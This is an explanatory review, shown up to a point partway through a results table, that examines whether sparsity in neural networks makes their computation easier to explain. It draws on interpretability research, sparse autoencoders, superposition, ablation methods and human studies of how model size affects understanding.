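# Does sparsity by itself make neural computation easier to explain?

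## What can be sparse in a neural network, and what counts as explaining it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures its error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, and the field of interpretability tries to recover it. A network is sparse when most of the numbers in some part of it are zero, and dense when most of them are not. Many researchers have hoped that sparse networks, or sparse descriptions of ordinary ones, would be easier to understand, since a connection whose weight is zero needs no explanation.

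That hope depends on what "understand" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. The researchers also doubt that a sparser description is always more interpretable.

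### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work uses. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

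Attention layers move information between positions. Each one contains several heads working in parallel. For position *i*, a head computes an attention weight A_ij for every position *j* up to and including *i*; these weights are positive and add up to one. If x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, the head adds

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

to the stream at position *i*. The matrix W_V selects what information to copy, W_O determines how it enters the stream at its destination, and the attention weights determine which positions it comes from. Despite their name, attention weights are not weights in the sense of trained parameters, because the model computes them afresh for each input.

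Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. They consist of hidden units called neurons, typically four times as many as there are entries in the residual stream. Each neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applying a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

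Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.98 gives 0.02. When researchers call two language models equally capable, they usually mean that the two have the same loss.

### Where the zeros can be

Five different things go by the name of sparsity in this literature.

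| Kind | What is mostly zero | Does the pattern change with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | The connections of the network | No |
| Activation sparsity | The activations of the neurons on any one input | Yes |
| Attention sparsity | The attention weights from one position to the others | Usually |
| Sparse dictionary code | The coefficients that rebuild an activation vector from a large learned list of directions | Yes |
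| Sparse circuit | A list marking which parts of the network carry out one task | Fixed for a task, or found anew for each example |

A network can have one kind of sparsity without another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained models in which as few as 0.1% of the weights were non-zero, compared with 25% of the activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) instead kept the weights dense and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any position. Pruning, the removal of weights from a network, also produces weight sparsity, as does the search for "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained alone. Ordinary attention is sparse only in the looser sense that a few positions receive nearly all of the weight, because the usual formula for attention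 weights never gives an exact zero.

A dictionary code or a circuit is a sparse description of a network that may itself be entirely dense. Dictionary codes usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of a model's components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The nodes may be whole attention heads or single neurons, so two circuits of twelve nodes can cover very different amounts of the network.

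The vector (3, 0, −0.5, 0, 1) has an L0 of 3, the number of non-zero entries, and an L1 of 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, the sum of the absolute values. A top-k rule with k = 2 keeps the two largest entries and turns the vector into (3, 0, 0, 0, 1). Vectors with the same L1 can have different L0s. The vector (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) also has an L1 of 4.5, but its L0 is 5. Researchers still use L1 as a training penalty because it falls smoothly as an entry shrinks, whereas L0 stays the same until the entry reaches zero, so it gives no gradient for training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained their sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues fixed L0 by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix (by absolute value) after every training step, and Korznikov and colleagues applied top-k to the neurons.

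### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron often does not stand for one recognisable thing. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues examined, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic.

A polysemantic neuron responds to a mixture of features, but "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as much as "cat" does. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. The third counts properties that a sufficiently large network would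 reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Elhage and colleagues use this as their working definition, though they admit it is slightly circular. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a single neuron carries it.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The false reading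 on the two far corners is about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. This interference does little harm as long as two features seldom occur at once. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The sparsity in this experiment is in the data, where each feature is rare. If real networks work similarly, they should have polysemantic neurons, and a sparse dictionary is a natural way to look for the features behind them. But superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons could also have other causes.

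### Removing parts to see what breaks

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers remove it and observe the output, a procedure called ablation. Later layers still need an input, so the researchers have to replace the part's output with some other value. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the part's average output over many inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation inserts the part's output on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

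A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. A set of parts is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Neither property implies the other. When an output requires both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient alone, whereas when either one is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real transformers contain both arrangements. Some attention heads have backups that become active when the main head is ablated. In one measurement, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the main head looked much less important than it was. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that when several parts carry the same information, inserting the signal from any one of them can flip a decision that no single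 removal would change.

Korznikov and colleagues tested an 11-neuron circuit in their model, which assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98 after the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When they set every neuron outside the circuit to zero, 95 per cent of that probability remained. When they zeroed only the 11 neurons in the circuit, 20 per cent remained. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient and largely necessary for this one prediction. This conclusion applies only to neurons, because the attention heads stayed in place in both tests.

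The replacement value can greatly change such results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation the harsher method because all parts share the residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later parts inputs unlike any they had in training. Preserving performance under zero ablation therefore required keeping more components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found the opposite in a test of sufficiency. With only the identified components left in place, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation, 5 per cent under mean ablation and 3 per cent under resampling. The corresponding figures for necessity stayed between 74 and 81 per cent. A claim that a circuit is sufficient means little unless we know what replaced the rest of the network.

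Removing almost anything from a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare removing a circuit with removing a random set that has the same number and types of components. They define necessity as the additional accuracy lost when the circuit is removed instead of the random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy. A circuit that is necessary by this measure may still not be specific to its task. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own.

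### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible and unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case of all. (Papers on circuits also use "faithfulness" for a narrower quantity, the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains on its own.)

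Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation are no evidence that it is faithful, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model. Better decisions by users are no evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, which applies directly to networks made sparse to be readable. Because every explanation simplifies, they do not require perfect faithfulness and expect its degree to vary between tasks and inputs.

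Research on sparsity repeatedly uses three kinds of test. One is simulability, in which people try to predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version, proposed by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in 2017, in which participants see the input and the explanation but have no access to the model. This comes close to the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use. The test needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, because people who know the right answer to an easy question will often predict an accurate model's output correctly without help.

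Automated interpretability scores replace the person with a language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's method, which has three steps (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). GPT-4 is given texts with a neuron's activations marked and writes a short description. It then uses the description to simulate the neuron's activations, and the score measures how well these match the real ones. Because simulation takes a lot of compute, later researchers often use classification. In "detection", the language model picks out the texts on which the unit is active. In "fuzzing", it is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

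Korznikov and colleagues use a form of detection. A language model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples, 10 on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is silent. Random guessing would score 0.5. A description can score well even if it is too broad. For example, "days of the week" would score well for a neuron active only on "Tuesday", since few of the 10 silent examples would happen to mention another day. The active examples are also skewed towards strong activations, so the neuron's behaviour at low strength has little effect on the score.

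Neither kind of score shows that the model uses the unit in the way described. Showing that requires a causal test, in which the experimenter changes the unit and checks whether the output changes as the description implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, by checking whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

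### Crediting sparsity itself

If a sparse network scores better on one of these tests, sparsity may not be the reason, because sparse networks tend to differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Three comparisons test the main alternative explanations.

Comparing a sparse network with a dense network of equal loss tests whether the sparse one is clearer only because it does less. Zeros usually reduce capability, and a weaker model may have simpler contents. Designers often make sparse networks much wider to recover the lost capability, and with more neurons, each could have a narrower function even without any zeros. A comparison with a dense network of equal width tests for this effect. Korznikov and colleagues ran both comparisons on models trained on short children's stories. Their sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model of equal loss, with an eighth as many neurons, scored 0.605, and a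 dense model of equal width scored 0.667.

Each comparison leaves something uncontrolled, since the dense model of equal loss is narrower than the sparse one and the dense model of equal width has a lower loss. Together, the comparisons are fairly strong evidence that activation sparsity raised the score in this small model. Width also contributed, since the narrowest dense model scored 0.565, about 0.1 below the widest.

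The third comparison uses a network with random weights, either untrained or scrambled after training. It tests whether the text or the scoring method would produce clear descriptions whatever the network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of random network and in many settings got scores close to those from trained networks. Words are already distinct and mostly rare, so a unit that is active on a single word is easy to describe even in a network that has learned nothing. For circuits, the random sets that Li and Subramani remove serve as a similar comparison.

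Comparing circuit sizes fairly also requires using the same tasks and the same search method. Gao and colleagues found far smaller circuits with a learned pruning method than by simply ranking parts by estimated importance, so a difference in circuit size can come from the search alone. They used the same method on their sparse and dense models, so that comparison is fair. The circuits they interpreted by hand came from three tasks chosen for apparent simplicity, so these examples show what is possible in a sparse network but not what is typical.

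## Why would sparsity be expected to help, and where does the reasoning fail?

Researchers have given three reasons to expect sparsity to make a network easier to explain. It leaves fewer parts to keep in mind, it shortens the description of what the network does, and it may reveal the features the network actually uses. Fewer parts and a shorter description would make an explanation easier to use, but only recovering real features would make it more likely to be true.

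### Fewer parts to keep in mind

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream at each position has 768 entries, nearly all of them non-zero. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares this with a public sparse autoencoder for the same model, which has a dictionary of 25,000 entries but uses only about 65 for any one token. To find out what the model represents at that token, a reader has to look up about 65 entries instead of 768.

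Sparsity helps only if the reader can understand each dictionary entry without the others. Sixty-five active entries form 2,080 pairs, and the whole dictionary forms more than 300 million, far more than anyone could examine. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require a property they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Elhage and colleagues require a similar property, which they call decomposability, and say it lets people reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

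Sparsity does not make the parts of a computation separable. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of separate directions, but a plain list of the vector's 768 entries adds up in the same way. Even when the reconstruction is additive, the effects on the output may not be, because the later layers are nonlinear and may respond to a combination of features differently than to each one alone. The argument that fewer parts are easier to explain therefore applies only to separable parts, and experiments are needed to test whether people benefit even from those.

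### From the visual cortex to dictionary learning

The idea that sparsity reveals real structure comes from neuroscience. Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to an edge at one place, with one orientation and at one scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such cells would follow from a sparse code for natural images. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimised

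E = (squared reconstruction error) + λ · Σ S(a_i / σ)

Here a_i is the coefficient of pattern *i*, S is a function that grows with the size of the coefficient, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the patterns became small oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to. Three choices of S, including the absolute value used in the L1 penalty, gave similar results. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

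Olshausen and Field also tested their method on artificial images composed of known sparse components, and it recovered the components even when they were not at right angles. This is direct evidence that a sparsity penalty can find the true components of a signal, though only for signals built to be sparse. Photographs have no known set of true components to check the results against. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, and their evidence was the resemblance between their method's results and the cortex. They wanted an efficient code with statistically independent coefficients and did not claim that people would find it easier to understand.

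Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders for language models use the same idea. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. Infinitely many combinations of 131,072 coefficients would fit 512 numbers, so the right one can be found only if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Compressed sensing relies on the same condition. Even with sparsity, solving the problem exactly is computationally hard in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple autoencoder partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot use.

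### Why a sparsity penalty selects one set of axes

A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty works. Suppose every activation vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary made of these two directions reconstructs each vector with a single coefficient of 1, so the L1 is 1. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees changes its entries to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It still reconstructs every vector perfectly, but (1, 0) now requires the coefficients 0.71 and −0.71, and (0, 1) requires 0.71 and 0.71. The rotation raises the L1 from 1 to 1.41 and the L0 from 1 to 2.

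The two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and the same penalty on squared coefficients, since 0.71² + 0.71² is still about 1. But the L1 penalty at a rotation of θ is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is lowest when the dictionary lines up with the original axes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this as breaking the rotational symmetry that leaves dense codes without a preferred set of directions.

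However, the axes that the penalty selects depend on the data. If the activation vectors were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same penalty would select the diagonals, where each vector's L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 2. If the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation would give the same average L1 norm, so the penalty would select nothing. The penalty finds directions along which the data are sparse, and it is a further assumption that these are also the features the network uses.

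### When the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one

The assumption fails when features form hierarchies, as they often do. Suppose the directions of features *a* and *b* are perpendicular unit vectors. Feature *a* is present in every input and *b* in half of them, so half of the activation vectors are *a* and the other half are *a* + *b*. A dictionary of *a* and *b* describes how the data arose, but a dictionary of *a* and *a* + *b* reconstructs the vectors equally well.

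| Dictionary | Cost of input *a* | Cost of input *a* + *b* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b*, active entries (L0) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| *a* and *a* + *b*, active entries (L0) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| *a* and *b*, L1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| *a* and *a* + *b*, L1 with unit-length entries | 1 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The wrong dictionary is sparser by both measures. The comparison uses unit-length entries because training could otherwise lower the L1 norm just by making the entries longer and the coefficients smaller.

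The example comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*. They also prove that the way to the wrong answer is downhill. Let δ measure how much of *a* has moved into the entry for *b*, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the L1 cost is

p_both · (2 − δ) + p_a-only

where the two probabilities are those of seeing both features and of seeing *a* alone. Each increase in δ lowers the cost. (Their entries are not of unit length, so with the numbers above the cost falls from 1.5 to 1.0 instead of 1.21.)

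Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four features in a 50-dimensional space. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, it merged the two. The space had far more dimensions than features, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the merging.

Suppose *a* stands for "starts with S" and *b* for the word "short". The merged dictionary has one latent that is active on words starting with S, except "short", and another that covers "short" together with its first letter. Someone labeling the first latent from a sample of texts that activate it would call it "starts with S" and miss the exception. Because the merged dictionary loses no information, it could count as another correct description, unless later layers read the first letter from the direction *a*. In that case, it splits one cause between two latents,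 and switching off the "starts with S" latent would leave the letter intact for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in the dictionaries of real language models.

A dictionary that is too narrow produces a related error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an autoencoder with only one latent on a parent and a child feature. The latent became a mixture of the two, with the child's component about a quarter the size of the parent's. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active more often.

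### Sparse data encourage shared neurons

So far the sparsity has been in the description. Sparsity in the data can have the opposite effect on the network's own neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with the toy networks behind the pentagon described earlier. Each input x is a list of *n* features. Every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer than *n* hidden dimensions, h = Wx, and tries to restore it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises

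L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature *i*. Without the ReLU, and in a simplified form, this loss splits into two parts:

Σ_i I_i · (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j · (W_i · W_j)²

W_i is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a network without the ReLU, the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions never outweighs the interference.

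When features are rare, the ReLU can reduce the interference between them. If only feature *i* is present, at strength 1, the interference on feature *j* becomes I_j · ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)². A negative product W_i · W_j then adds no interference, as in the pentagon, and a slightly negative b_j also removes the interference from small positive products.

A network with one hidden dimension can handle two equally important features in two ways. It can store the first and output a constant for the second, or it can make them share the dimension by giving them weights 1 and −1, so that the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. With sharing, the ReLU restores each feature perfectly when the other is absent, but two features at full strength cancel out. If both features are present in every input, the expected loss is 0.083 for storing only one and 0.333 for sharing. If each is present in only 10 per cent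 of inputs, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003. Sharing has the lower loss when each feature is present in fewer than about 57 per cent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between such solutions as sparsity and importance change.

In the shared solution, the hidden unit stands for one feature when it is positive and for the other when it is negative, so sparser data have made the unit's meaning less clear. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some neurons must stand for more than one feature whenever there are more features than neurons.

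Bricken and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of making the neurons sparse too during training, and went as far as allowing only one to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present and determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the token perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

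Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Activation sparsity alone therefore does not guarantee that any given neuron represents only one thing. Partial gains are still possible, such as the higher scores that Korznikov and colleagues measured in their sparse model.

### A sparse code can be a long one

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that researchers should minimise the length of a description instead of the number of active entries. To transmit a sparse code, one has to state which entries are active and how strongly. With a dictionary of D entries and B bits for each strength, the length is at most about

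L0 · (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0, but each entry takes more bits to specify. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, with B = 7, the length is 65 · (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 activations directly. The sparsest possible code uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so a single entry is always enough. Its length is about 2,006 bits, which is longer than the autoencoder's code but shorter than the dense one. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.

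These figures make both sparse codes look better than they are. The autoencoder reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas the other two codes lose nothing. The calculation also leaves out the dictionary's length, because it is fixed while the data can grow without limit. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 entries but not for one larger than any dataset.

Ayonrinde and colleagues showed the trade-off more directly by training autoencoders on handwritten digits, with different widths and sparsities but the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had small fragments and points. The code with the shortest description was intermediate in sparsity, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Judged by eye, the strokes are the most useful of the three,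 but minimising L0 would have selected the memorised digits instead.

Minimizing description length also avoids some needless splitting. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in half of all inputs. With one entry per feature, the average L0 is 1.0, and reporting whether each entry is active takes 1 bit per entry, or 2 bits in total. Adding a third entry for the combination, so that at most one entry is active at a time, lowers the L0 to 0.75 but raises the description length to 2.43 bits.

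For hierarchical features, the result depends on the format of the code. Suppose half of the inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. Separate entries for "animal" and "bird" take 1.81 bits, while merged entries for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" take 1.62. Minimising description length then leads to the same kind of mistake as minimising L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by sending "bird" only when "animal" is active, which takes 1.5 bits. The shortest code is then the right one, but only because the hierarchy was built into the format.

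### What the recovery of features requires

Mathematicians have proved that sparse methods can recover true features, but only under conditions that nobody can fully check in a language model. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that each activation vector is a sum of fixed feature directions, with strengths that are never negative and mostly zero. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) adds a limit on how many features one data point may contain, because separating them can become impossible without one. The directions must also be sufficiently distinct. When they overlap too much, several sparse combinations produce the same activation vector, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and nobody can tell from the data which one is correct.

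Features must also occur in varied combinations. Zhao notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always appear together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, include this variety among their conditions for two training runs to reach the same result. They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee the same result, because two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different entries on the same input. Even when two runs agree, they may not have found the true features. Two runs on the *a* and *b* data could both return *a* and *a* + *b*.

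The researcher also has to choose the right amount of sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 features at right angles, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, training produced mixtures of correlated features, which had a lower reconstruction error than the true features under the same limit (2.73 compared with 4.88). Researchers often rank autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here that would have ranked the mixtures above the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the correct L0 the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. Too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

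Even with suitable data, training may stop at a wrong solution. Tang and colleagues show that an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true features. Their loss has no separate sparsity penalty. Adding one would rule out some of these solutions, but not the merged dictionary of *a* and *a* + *b*. They also give a case in which one latent responds to two features and another never becomes active. The error there could be lower, but the gradient is zero, so ordinary training can't reduce it further.

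Meeting all of these conditions would identify the sparse components of the activations, which may not be the components that later layers use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a latent can be monosemantic and help reconstruct the activations without being a causally meaningful unit. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained without regard to how their latents affect the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues use those effects as an independent test of whether a latent means what it seems to mean.

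## Do people understand a model better when it has fewer parts?

Most experiments on this question have used models much simpler than a neural network. Researchers typically recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and showed them a formula or a list of rules that they could read in full. The results are direct evidence about how the size of an explanation affects understanding, but only indirect evidence about sparse networks.

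### Predicting a model, following it and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The smaller version used two features:

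price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

The larger version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two versions also gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

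Participants first guessed what the model would predict. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. The reported test statistics imply a large advantage over the other groups, about 0.9 standard deviations. A repetition with 750 people and lower prices gave about 1.0. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Reducing the number of features helped mainly when people could see the coefficients. In the first experiment, the effect was about four times as large for them as for people who could not.

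Showing people a model with fewer parts did not make them follow it more closely. Following it would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants' own final estimates. But people who saw the two-feature formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's predictions than people whose eight-feature formula was hidden (p = 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second). A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their initial estimates towards the model's. For example, someone who goes from $1.0 million to $1.3 million when the model predicts $1.5 million has moved 60 per cent of the way. These two groups again did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

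Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would catch a mistake by including an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the apartment at about $1.5 million. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not, by about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment but did in the second and third.

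Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, supports this. As before, without a warning, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not. The difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

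### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

"Fewer parts" can mean fewer rules, shorter rules or fewer concepts. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these separately in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Each rule linked some conditions to a recommended meal or medicine. The recommendations were for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used lists of these rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a suggested one, or judge whether changing one condition would make a suggestion right or wrong. The table shows how each variation in the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

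| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (medicines) | Extra seconds (meals) |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "rainy and grumpy". New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of more rules and longer recommendations were significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either.

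Lage and colleagues expected that defining a concept separately would help people, because it shortens the rules that use the concept. It slowed people down instead, perhaps because they would rather work through one long line than two short ones. A sparse dictionary also shortens descriptions by adding concepts, since each of its entries is new to the reader. At six seconds each, the 65 or so active entries in the GPT-2 autoencoder described earlier would take about six and a half minutes for a single token. This is a rough extrapolation, since the experiment tested at most five concepts.

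None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably appeared in the response times instead. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed condition than to make simple predictions, and they got more of those questions wrong.

The results also come from a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a more recent experiment in which people predicted a model's output from rules or numerical weights, kept 340 people and excluded another 300 after a comprehension check. Many people cannot follow these formats, so such studies measure the effect of size only on those who can.

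### How many concepts people can use

Explanations of image classifiers are often weighted lists of visible concepts. One explanation of the prediction "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table and assigns points to 35 more concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested shorter lists on 125 people. Participants looked at ten photographs and marked which of the listed concepts each one contained. The interface added up the points for four possible classes, and the class with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of a list.

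| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

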